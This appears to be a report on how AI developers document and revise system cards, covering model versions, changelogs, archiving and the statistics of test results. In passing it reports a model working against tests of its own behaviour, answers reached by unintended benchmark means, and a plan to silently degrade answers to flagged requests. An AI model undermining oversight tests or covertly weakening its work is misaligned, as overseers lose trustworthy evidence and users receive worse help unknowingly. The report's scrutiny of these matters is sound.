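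### Can language models make schemas unnecessary?

The speed of that project supports an objection to schemas. If a language model can turn any PDF into whatever form a reader wants, developers could reasonably spend their time on better testing instead of data files. Extraction is cheap. The Atlas pipeline cost Mamirov and colleagues less than $3.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) shows how well this works in practice. The project ranks methods for analysing networks, using a fairly small language model to extract their results from research papers. Extracting every result in one step was less reliable than working in separate stages. The team had to adapt its instructions to each language model it tried, so that the model would name methods consistently and ignore tables about deliberately incomplete versions of a method. The team also needed a more advanced model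 to find how many times researchers had repeated each experiment. Better models will probably make much of this effort unnecessary.

Small error rates still matter in a large comparison. If a model extracts each value correctly 99% of the time, a comparison of 50 models on eight fields each would have about four wrong values out of 400, and a reader wouldn't know which four. Checking all 400 against the PDFs would take up much of the time saved by automatic extraction.

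Charts are harder for software to read than text. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that models that can process images are good at reconstructing the structure of the table behind a chart, but often get the values wrong. Removing the printed numbers from the charts raised the average error by roughly 5%. On a refusal rate of 98%, an error of that size would be almost five percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models. This matters for newer system cards such as OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6, which shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. The curve is more informative, but software has to estimate every point on it unless OpenAI also supplies the values.

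Models can also help catch mistakes in data that people prepared. *PlotPick* (2026) reports errors in the answer key for eight charts in ChartX, a test of chart reading. The errors were found in a review of charts on which several models disagreed with the key. Running several models on the same system card and checking their disagreements by hand could similarly reduce extraction errors.

Cross-checking cannot recover a fact that the developer left out. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a language model that writes model cards from a project's files. When the researchers withheld the project's paper, the number of empty sections rose considerably. If a model filled those sections anyway, its text would be guesswork. Similarly, if a system card gives a refusal rate without the number of requests, a better reader can only confirm with more certainty that the number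 is missing.

Undefined terms cause a similar problem. A model can copy "harmful requests" accurately from two cards, but if the cards don't define the term, the extracted text won't show whether both developers count a request for medication doses as harmful. A model can also accurately copy a mistake. In a footnote to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic states that its earlier card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 printed a result as 16.53× when the correct value was 22.33×. Someone who extracts that figure from the Sonnet card will get the wrong value unless they also read the Fable 5 footnote.

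The objection therefore holds for facts that a developer states clearly in text or tables, which outsiders can now convert with little effort. It is much weaker for sample sizes, snapshots, definitions and the values behind charts. Language models could also make a schema less work to use. Marino and colleagues suggest having one fill in Compliance Cards from existing documents. A developer's staff could then check the draft and add whatever the documents omit.

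### Fields that stay empty

A schema doesn't guarantee that anyone will enter useful information. Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every record contained all the fields that CycloneDX requires, but the average completeness score was only 54 out of 100. The table shows how many records had something in each field.

| Field | Share of records with an entry |
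|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every record has a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contain more than placeholder text. A program that checks only whether the field is empty would pass nearly all the records. Energy consumption appears in 19 records, which fits the earlier finding that Hugging Face's emissions field was empty for all 26 code-generation models examined.

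The zero for intended use is suspicious. Mamirov and colleagues found so many headings for usage that some of these publishers must have described what their models are for. The OWASP tool probably failed to recognise the information or put it in another field, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may have affected their results. An empty field in an automatically generated record can therefore mean that the publisher omitted the fact or that the software missed it.

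But the tool can't explain all the gaps, because some publishers' records were much fuller than others'. Technical limitations had an entry in 49% of the records for models whose pages listed both a research paper and training datasets, compared with only 7% for models whose pages listed neither.

Test results have similar gaps. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the 31 formats they had gathered. The model's name was always present. The sample size was present 30% of the time, and the temperature was present 23% of the time. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. When every result was weighted equally instead, the platform the model ran on was missing or marked unknown in 98% of results. In this database, the question about models tested on at least 500 requests would often have no answer.

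The schema permits these gaps on purpose. For example, it requires the record's creation date but not the date of the test. Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results. When a setting is unknown, they leave it blank instead of assuming a default value. A developer recording its own tests would seldom need to leave such gaps, since its logs should contain most of the missing details.

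## Which model and version does a document describe, and do old versions survive?

A fully reported test result can still mislead a reader who attributes it to the wrong model. Developers sell several systems under one name and revise their documents after publication, sometimes within a day. Anyone who quotes a system card therefore needs to know which system the developer tested and which version of the card they are quoting.

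### One name, several systems

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* uses the name "GPT-5" for five models. They are a fast model called gpt-5-main, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, a "mini" version of each, and an even smaller "nano" version for software developers. ChatGPT users who reach their usage limits get a mini version for their remaining questions, so one person may use two models in an afternoon. A sixth label, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to the reasoning model on a setting with "parallel test time compute", which uses extra computing power to make several attempts at the same question.

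Developers also save snapshots of a model during training, and they sometimes test earlier ones as well as the last. Anthropic states in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that its results come from the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise. For biological risks, it tested several snapshots, along with a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model could do, but the highest score may come from a version that no customer can use. Anyone who copies that score into a table of Sonnet 5 results should note this.

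A developer can release one model as two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, programs that detect requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at release. Someone who tests Fable 5's hacking skills in one of these apps is therefore mostly testing Opus 4.8.

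Anthropic chose which of the two products to test depending on the question, and labelled the results accordingly. Two days after publication, it corrected the labels on charts in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". It also corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 did best on one test, from "max effort" to "high effort".

Refusal rates from two companies may describe different layers of a product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports prohibited-content tests run without the safeguards around the model, because OpenAI wants to know whether the model behaves acceptably by itself. Anthropic states that its Sonnet 5 tests "include safeguards", but it is contrasting this model with the helpful-only version, so the phrase may mean only that the model had its normal training. Readers can't tell whether the product's filters were on as well.

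A developer can also update a model without renaming it. OpenAI's deployment safety page listed an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a separate addendum for a Luna update on 29 October. Someone whose notes mention "GPT-6 Luna" in early October and again in November may have used two or three versions. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

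### GPT-5.4 Pro and the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published only one card that day, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected that the Pro version had no card and, as far as they could find, no published safety tests. ("SOTA" means state of the art.) OpenAI had published capability scores for Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3%, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

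Mahajan and the co-author found the problem by accident. They meant to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran them on GPT-5.2 Pro, and spent $6,000. The Pro scores were much higher than they expected. When they looked for OpenAI's own figures to compare, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

Readers then corrected Mahajan and the co-author on two points, and the pair added the corrections to the top of the post. The practice was older than they had thought, dating back at least to a model called o3-pro. Pro is also probably the Thinking model inside a *scaffold*, software that runs the model several times and selects the best answer, rather than a separate model. Mahajan and the co-author kept their complaint anyway, arguing that the whole system can do more than the model alone. They added that OpenAI evidently agrees, since it charges much more for Pro and lists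 it separately for software developers.

OpenAI had defended the practice before. Commenters on the post by Mahajan and a co-author quoted OpenAI's statement that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3", so readers could find the safety details in the o3 card. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the Thinking results "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because gpt-5-thinking was close to OpenAI's "High" threshold and Pro's extra computing power could raise the score. One commenter noted that OpenAI had not explicitly said the same about later Pro models, although its documentation implied it.

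The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, identifies GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computing, and again calls the main results strong proxies for Pro's. OpenAI says it tested Pro separately where the parallel setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected to this reasoning in the case of o3-pro. He said people use the term "system card" because "the model isn't the only thing that matters", and that OpenAI should have said so if it had skipped a full assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz objected more narrowly that the safety framework relies on test results and that o3-pro's results were presumably different, so he wanted to see them on the charts.

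OpenAI's argument is stronger for some tests than for others. Running a model several times does not teach it anything, so a result about its political bias probably carries over to Pro, but a result about how much it could help someone build a weapon may not. OpenAI's exception for GPT-5 shows that the company knows this. The practical danger in March was probably small. OpenAI was already applying its safeguards for High cybersecurity capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards.

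A customer deciding whether to buy Pro still had to guess whether the Thinking card applied to it. The GPT-5.5 card explains this in two sentences. For GPT-5.4, outsiders could do a rough check, as one commenter suggested, by running Thinking many times, asking a model to choose the best answer, and comparing that answer with one from a single run. They could not reproduce OpenAI's scaffold exactly, because the company doesn't give customers the model's full reasoning.

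### Google's Deep Think update

Google had a similar dispute a few weeks earlier. On 12 February 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

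The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had conducted additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

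A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore spent the week using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to evaluations of its predecessor. The published ARC-AGI-2 scores fit that explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% is close to the Deep Think result and Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% is far below it. But longer reasoning can also raise scores substantially, so they don't prove which model Deep Think used.

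If Gallagher is right, this case is more serious than that of GPT-5.4 Pro, because Google would have relied on tests of different weights, while OpenAI relied on tests of the same weights in a different setting. Outsiders can't tell whether Gallagher is right, because Google identified the underlying model only in reply to an enquiry and Gallagher mentions no published results from the additional evaluations. A public record of the exact snapshot behind each product and mode would have let them tell.

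### How developers record revisions

A model's card may change after publication. Anthropic puts a dated changelog near the front of the PDF. The Claude Mythos Preview card came out on 7 April 2026. The next day, Anthropic corrected two typos in model names, updated its description of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report, and removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly credited to Mythos Preview. The misattribution would have been hard for an outsider to catch because only Anthropic had the original conversation. Anyone who had copied the quotation from the first version would need to see the changelog to learn of the error.

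The most useful changelog entries include both the old and the new text. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 74.72% to 74.01%. The changelog gives both figures, the section and the reason: an improved check had found nine more questions that the model had answered by unintended means. A researcher who recorded the old number can replace it without opening the rest of the card. One entry for the Fable 5 card mentions only "a minor error in our description of the results" of one chart. A reader would have to compare the two versions to learn what the error was.

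Developers sometimes explain a correction to one document in a different document. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 card that its scores on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, reflected two changes to the test, but they reflected only one. It issued a correction to that card and explained the mistake in the Sonnet 5 card. The effect on the scores was negligible.

Developers can also send corrections directly to journalists. In a 1 July update to *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026), The Decoder reported that Anthropic had sent it a corrected BrowseComp chart the day after the launch. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Sonnet 5*, has its own changelog, where an August entry records a price change. Someone following Sonnet 5 through the system card alone could miss both kinds of change.

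OpenAI publishes its cards as web pages and marks some additions where they occur. The GPT-5.6 card from July has a change log at the top, and a passage about an automated attacker called GPT-Red begins with "Added August 3, 2026", so readers can tell that the passage was not part of the evidence OpenAI published at launch. In the update notice on the GPT-5.5 web page, however, OpenAI doesn't identify the section it changed. For larger changes, OpenAI often issues a separate addendum, which leaves the original card intact.

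Marking insertions works well as long as a developer only adds text. If it deletes or rewrites a passage, nothing is left on the page to mark, and a list of changes like Anthropic's becomes more useful. Google's practice is harder to judge from the Deep Think case. Google gave the next model a new card but, by Gallagher's account, commented on the additional evaluations only when asked. A dated note in an existing card would have given other readers the same information.

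### The Fable 5 safeguard that users would not see

The hardest test of Anthropic's changelogs came with the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026. The introduction described new restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned that its models could speed up AI development, including at companies with weaker safeguards.

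For cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5 handed the request to another model. For AI development, Anthropic planned something different. The next day, Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage at length, crediting Jonathon Ready with having noticed it. Anthropic had written that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer, but less effectively. The company listed three possible methods:

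- Prompt modification, which changes the request before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity while it writes.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of extra or existing weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

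Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with the company's goals. A researcher testing Fable 5's skill at chip design could also have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic had weakened the answers. Even if the researcher had noted the correct model name and snapshot, the result would have described a different system from the one other users had.

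Many AI researchers were angry, and Anthropic soon changed the policy. Willison quoted its apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff." He also quoted its developer account, which announced that, starting that week, requests flagged for AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like those flagged for cybersecurity and biology. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

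Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, two days after publishing it. The changelog lists a new description of the safeguard in section 1.5, a deleted footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, an edited section on model welfare, and even the deletion of a single word, "further". It links to the developer account's announcement but omits the facts that caused the argument.

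| | Original section 1.5 | Revised section 1.5 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would users know? | No | Yes, through a notice in the apps or a reason for the refusal | Doesn't mention that the first safeguard was hidden |
| Effect on a flagged request | A less effective answer from Fable 5 | An answer from an Opus model, or a refusal | Mentions only the new fallback to Opus |
| Methods | Prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning | Classifiers that detect the topic | Not listed |
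| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic | "Should not impact the vast majority" of AI development or research | Not listed |

Someone who opened the card for the first time on 12 June would learn that the safeguard had changed. They could follow the link to the announcement, or turn to the section on model welfare, where Anthropic deliberately kept some discussion of the first version. To read the full original description, they would need a copy of the 9 June file or a quotation like Willison's. His excerpt leaves out the deleted footnote, so they would need the file to read that. The volunteer's web copy of Anthropic's card has the revised text, so it includes neither the full original description nor the footnote.

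Anthropic had good reason to rewrite the section, because a card that still described a hidden safeguard would have misinformed new customers. The company had also disclosed the safeguard voluntarily, and the disclosure worked as hoped. Outsiders found the one paragraph, in a document of more than 300 pages, within about a day. Keeping the 9 June version available beside the new one, with a link from the changelog, would have served both new customers and people trying to understand what had happened.

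### How outsiders keep old versions

A link to a system card often leads to whichever version is current. In July 2026, the tracking service ConductAtlas recorded two different files at the same Anthropic web address, both titled as the Sonnet 5 card. Readers who follow an article's link to the first file now reach the second. If the citation includes the version's date and the section number, they can at least tell that they are looking at different text.

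Losing an old card can also leave a newer one incomplete. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for its method of checking whether the model had memorised the answers to a coding test, and to the Opus 4.7 card for details of the software that ran another test. This saves space in an already long document, but anyone checking the Sonnet 5 results needs all three cards, possibly years later.

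The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the best-known source for old web pages, stores dated copies. Its software visits pages at varying intervals, and anyone can ask the archive to save a page. The original Fable 5 card was current for only about two days, so a first visit on 12 June would have missed it. A researcher who expects to rely on a card should save the file on the day it is published and ask the archive to save it too. There seems to be no published count of how many system cards have moved or disappeared.

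A *hash* helps readers check whether a saved PDF is the file the developer published. It is a short code that software computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file, even a single comma, produces a different code. The most common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. ConductAtlas lists a hash beginning 0ce49aa4 for the earlier of its two Sonnet 5 files and one beginning 33573adb for the later. Someone who saved the card at launch can compute its hash in a few seconds and see whether it matches either.

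Matching hashes show that the two files are identical, but not who wrote them. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, because correcting a comma alters the hash as much as reversing a conclusion does. If ConductAtlas had altered its copy before computing the hash, the hash would match the altered file. A hash published by the developer, or a separate copy in a public archive, would guard against this.

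### What a change tracker finds

Automated trackers save people from checking each page by hand. ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* says that the service follows 789 documents from 343 companies, mostly terms of service and privacy policies. It downloads each one daily and computes a hash. If the hash has changed, software compares the text with the previous version to decide whether the change is substantive. The service stores both files, with the time of capture and a reference to the Wayback Machine where one exists. Claude models then help write a summary and rate the severity.

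The filter doesn't always work. On 7 September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 card. The comparison shows that only the "Keep reading" links at the bottom of the page had changed, with newer articles replacing some older ones. ConductAtlas summarized this as OpenAI removing a reference to an article about a security incident, which sounds as if the company might be hiding something. The service also called the change editorial and rated it as low severity, but a subscriber would still have received a false alarm.

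The same comparison shows a more serious limitation, which is that ConductAtlas was tracking a short introductory page, while the system card itself is on OpenAI's deployment safety site. The page had 14 sentences before the change and 13 afterwards, far too few for a full card. If OpenAI had rewritten a test result in the card, this record would not have shown it. Anyone using a tracker should check which page it downloads before treating the absence of a recorded change as evidence that nothing has changed.

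A week after the launch of Sonnet 5, the service had a copy of the right document, but most of the changes it reported were trivial. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports an update on 14 July with one sentence added, one removed and 251 modified. Nearly all of the modifications were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. A likely cause is the way software extracts text from a PDF, because adding a changelog near the front pushes later text onto different pages, and page numbers end up in the middle of extracted sentences. The only substantive change the service identified was a changelog entry dated 10 July, about a recipe for reproducing the BrowseComp result through Anthropic's public API.

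The original card is consistent with this account. The version Anthropic published on 30 June has no changelog. Its BrowseComp section (8.9.2) gives Sonnet 5's score as 84.7% and lists the tools, effort level and limits on text length, but doesn't explain how to reproduce the score through the public interface. The revision would therefore help an outsider trying to do so. ConductAtlas rated the change low severity, but its ratings are designed for customers worried about their rights, whose priorities differ from a researcher's.

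Two details in the record are harder to accept. The service gives 14 July as the "effective date", four days after the date in Anthropic's changelog. Either Anthropic put the file online some days after dating it, or the tracker missed the change in its daily checks. The count of 251 changes also can't be checked on the site. On the page where the altered sentences should appear, ConductAtlas (2026) states that both versions are PDFs and "cannot be text-compared". Its software must have extracted some text to count the changes, but subscribers would need both files and their own comparison program to confirm that the other 250 or so were harmless.

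Comparing structured data is much easier. Library Innovation Lab's *Binoc* (2026) describes a tool from Harvard's law library that compares two versions of a dataset. The tool produces a short changelog for people and a complete list of changes for software. In an example using lists of variables from a health survey, the changelog names only three of the six variables that had disappeared, while the complete list gives the name, position and values of all six.

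If each card came with a results file, a tool like this could show the correction to Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score as one changed value, even if the page numbers had changed too. It would not have helped much with the Fable 5 safeguard, which Anthropic described in a paragraph of prose. Someone still has to save and read both versions to find changes like that.

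## Can outsiders check the test results in system cards?

A reader who has the right version of a card and knows which model snapshot the developer tested can start checking the results. The reader can recalculate a score from published data, rerun the test, or judge whether the score supports the developer's conclusion. Each check needs different material and catches different faults.

| Check | What an outsider needs | Faults it can reveal |
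|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the score | The grade for each answer, the sample size, and the rules for refusals, repeated runs and adjustments | Miscounting, or a flattering way of counting |
| Running the test again | The prompts, the grader and its instructions, the settings, access to the same snapshot, any software around the model, logs of what an agent did, and enough computing power | A score that depends on luck or on an undisclosed setup |
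| Judging the conclusion | The sample size, how the developer chose the prompts, a comparison such as experts' scores, and a threshold set in advance | A conclusion stronger than the evidence |

### Recalculating a score

Anyone can recalculate a few of the scores in the GPT-5.6 card. One is for HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the test's scoring criteria, so OpenAI adjusts for length. It leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged and subtracts 1.47 points for every additional 500 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, scored 64.1 before the adjustment, with answers averaging 3,228 characters. Subtracting 3.6 points for the extra 1,228 characters gives 60.5, the figure OpenAI reports.

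The adjustment can change which model is ahead. On the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 before the adjustment and Sol scored 55.6. Sol wrote shorter answers, so after the adjustment it led 57.0 to 56.5. A reader who finds the penalty too harsh can use the unadjusted scores, because OpenAI published both.

Refusals raise a similar problem. OpenAI has a 60-question test of the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals and partial answers given for safety reasons counted as wrong, and 83.8% when they counted as right. OpenAI's threshold for concern is 80%, so whether the model crosses it depends on the counting rule. OpenAI reports the higher figure to avoid underestimating what the model knows, which is sensible in a test for danger. 83.8% of 60 is not a whole number of questions, so OpenAI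 presumably averaged several runs, and a reader can't recover the individual results.

Recalculating a score also assumes that the grades are correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a 41-item test of six companies' flagship models, scored by an automatic grader that looked for set phrases. The grader could mark "$8.4M" wrong because the answer key had "$8.4 million". It would make the same mistake on every run, so repeating the grading would not reveal it. Errors like this can change which model looks better, and an outsider needs the models' answers as well as the grades to catch them.

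The published answers might not be the model's real ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They trained programs to spot the swaps across 1,500 small models, varying how much each program could see. What mattered most was access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders lack when they have only the published answers. The models were simple classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

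### Running the test again

Repeating a test requires much more information. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer that says its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. Developers typically don't publish the prompts behind such a claim, the instructions to the raters, or the reason for choosing a particular threshold.

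Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside tester had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may be in the developers' documents and have been lost when someone copied the score into a database. Every record of a test of agents, which work through a task in many steps, lacked the plan and the limits that the tester had set.

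Repeat tests are also rare. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues used. They applied it regardless of sample size, so chance explains some of the disagreement, but it probably wouldn't produce disagreement in half the cases.

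Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports the same difficulty in a single document. Simula is a Norwegian research organisation, and its Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed the documents and did not test the models. It concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on one or more of the following:

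- Anthropic's internal testing software
- proprietary methods of evaluation
- large computing budgets
- configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public interface

For a time, outsiders could not try to check the test results because Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with an emergency US export-control directive. The shutdown was in effect when Simula published its analysis.

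Simula found similar obstacles in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either rival about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and inflate the score. But it criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated data that it had previously given.

An outsider who lacks one resource can sometimes make up for it with another. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries and a larger analysis program improved the estimate more than access to the model's internals did. A researcher with an ordinary customer account and enough money for queries could therefore audit a model for this kind of bias. Access to the model's internal activity mattered more for detecting lies by four large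 language models, and extra queries and computing power helped only modestly.

### How Anthropic presented the regressions

Simula's other main criticism is of how Anthropic reported results that got worse. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, included in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its own behaviour. Simula also reports that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and that the model had become worse at handling the risk of self-harm. All this is in the card, but Simula objects that Anthropic reported it "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

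That criticism fits the sevenfold increase best. In its launch post, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That description is based on Anthropic's automated assessment of many behaviours, so it can be true even if one behaviour became much more common. But someone who read only that description would not expect a sevenfold rise in any behaviour. The multiple is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. By contrast, OpenAI gave the rates in the GPT-5.6 card when it forecast that violations of its sexual-content rules would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%.

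The criticism is less convincing on self-harm. In the card's opening summary, on the third page, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the standing instructions in its Claude app had largely dealt with them. But those instructions apply only to Anthropic's app, so a company that builds its own product on the model can't assume that its product has the fix.

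Whether a result counts as a regression can also depend on which older model it is compared with. On safety tests for coding and computer use, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so its result was a regression from only one of them. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation and considers the pattern common among the leading developers.

### Comparing scores over time

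In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI advises against combining refusal scores from different system cards to track whether its models are getting safer. Its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from outside the card's own table "should generally not be considered directly comparable". The card describes several such changes.

| Change | OpenAI's reason | Consequence for a reader |
|---|---|---|
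| Older models retested on their latest snapshots | It keeps updating the models | GPT-5.5's score may differ from the one in its own card |
| "Harassment" and "hate" merged | The categories overlapped | Neither of the old series continues |
| "Violence" renamed "gore" | To distinguish it from requests about illegal violence | The test is the same, but a search for the old name misses it |
| Difficult prompts from real use in place of the standard tests | Models had nearly reached the top score | A lower score need not mean a worse model |
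| New method of forecasting violations | It has validated the technique more thoroughly | Nobody can fairly check the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card |

These are mostly good reasons. On one test of prompt injection, successive models scored 0.649, 0.971, 0.998 and 1.000. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 1.000, and readers can't use a test that every new model passes to judge which is safer. Retesting the older models also makes comparisons within the card fairer, since every model gets the same prompts and grader. A reader who wants a longer history can look for the newest table that includes both models they want to compare. The HealthBench table, for instance, goes back to GPT-5.

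The last change in the table limits outsiders the most. OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will break the rules by taking real conversations with the previous model, having the new model rewrite the final reply, and counting the violations automatically. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before release, and could have tested the method afterwards by comparing them with how often the model actually broke the rules. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that the method had changed too much for a fair comparison, and that it will prioritise making one possible in future. No one else can make the comparison, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

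### When a difference may be chance

Even two scores from the same table may differ only by luck. Suppose that two models each answer 100 separate questions, and that one scores 80% and the other 84%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 100) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The second model's lead is 4 points, so its true advantage could plausibly be as large as 15 points, or the first model could really be better by almost 7. Each model would have to answer about 700 questions before a four-point lead exceeded the margin.

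The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same 100 questions, because neither can benefit from an easier set. If they differ on 20 questions, with the better model right on 12 and the other on 8, the margin of error falls to about 9 points. To calculate this, a reader needs to know which questions each model got right, and can't learn that from two percentages in a card.

OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 scored below GPT-5.5 on two biology tests and that the difference could be noise. The tests have 60 and 156 questions, so noise is a plausible explanation. At a score of 84% on 60 questions, the margin of error for a single model is about 9 points. OpenAI also states that it looked for changes in its forecasts at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. Under that rule, about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.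 Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers can treat a single "significant" change with caution.

### What a clean result can show

A developer may report that a model gave no harmful answers in a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what such a result can show when the test is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without one, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of a clean result is 59%. From a clean result, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 174.

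Rarer failures take more prompts to detect. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 100, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%. The tester needs about 3,000 prompts if the rate is one in 1,000, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur argues that for the rarest and most catastrophic harms, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as tests by skilled attackers who can reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

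These figures hold only if the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found clear differences in wording and content. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write.

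Developers seldom publish the counts needed for such calculations. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures, Kaur found only one result with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Even when developers publish exact counts, they may not be the ones readers need. Anthropic reported for Claude 2 that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, 1.2%, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

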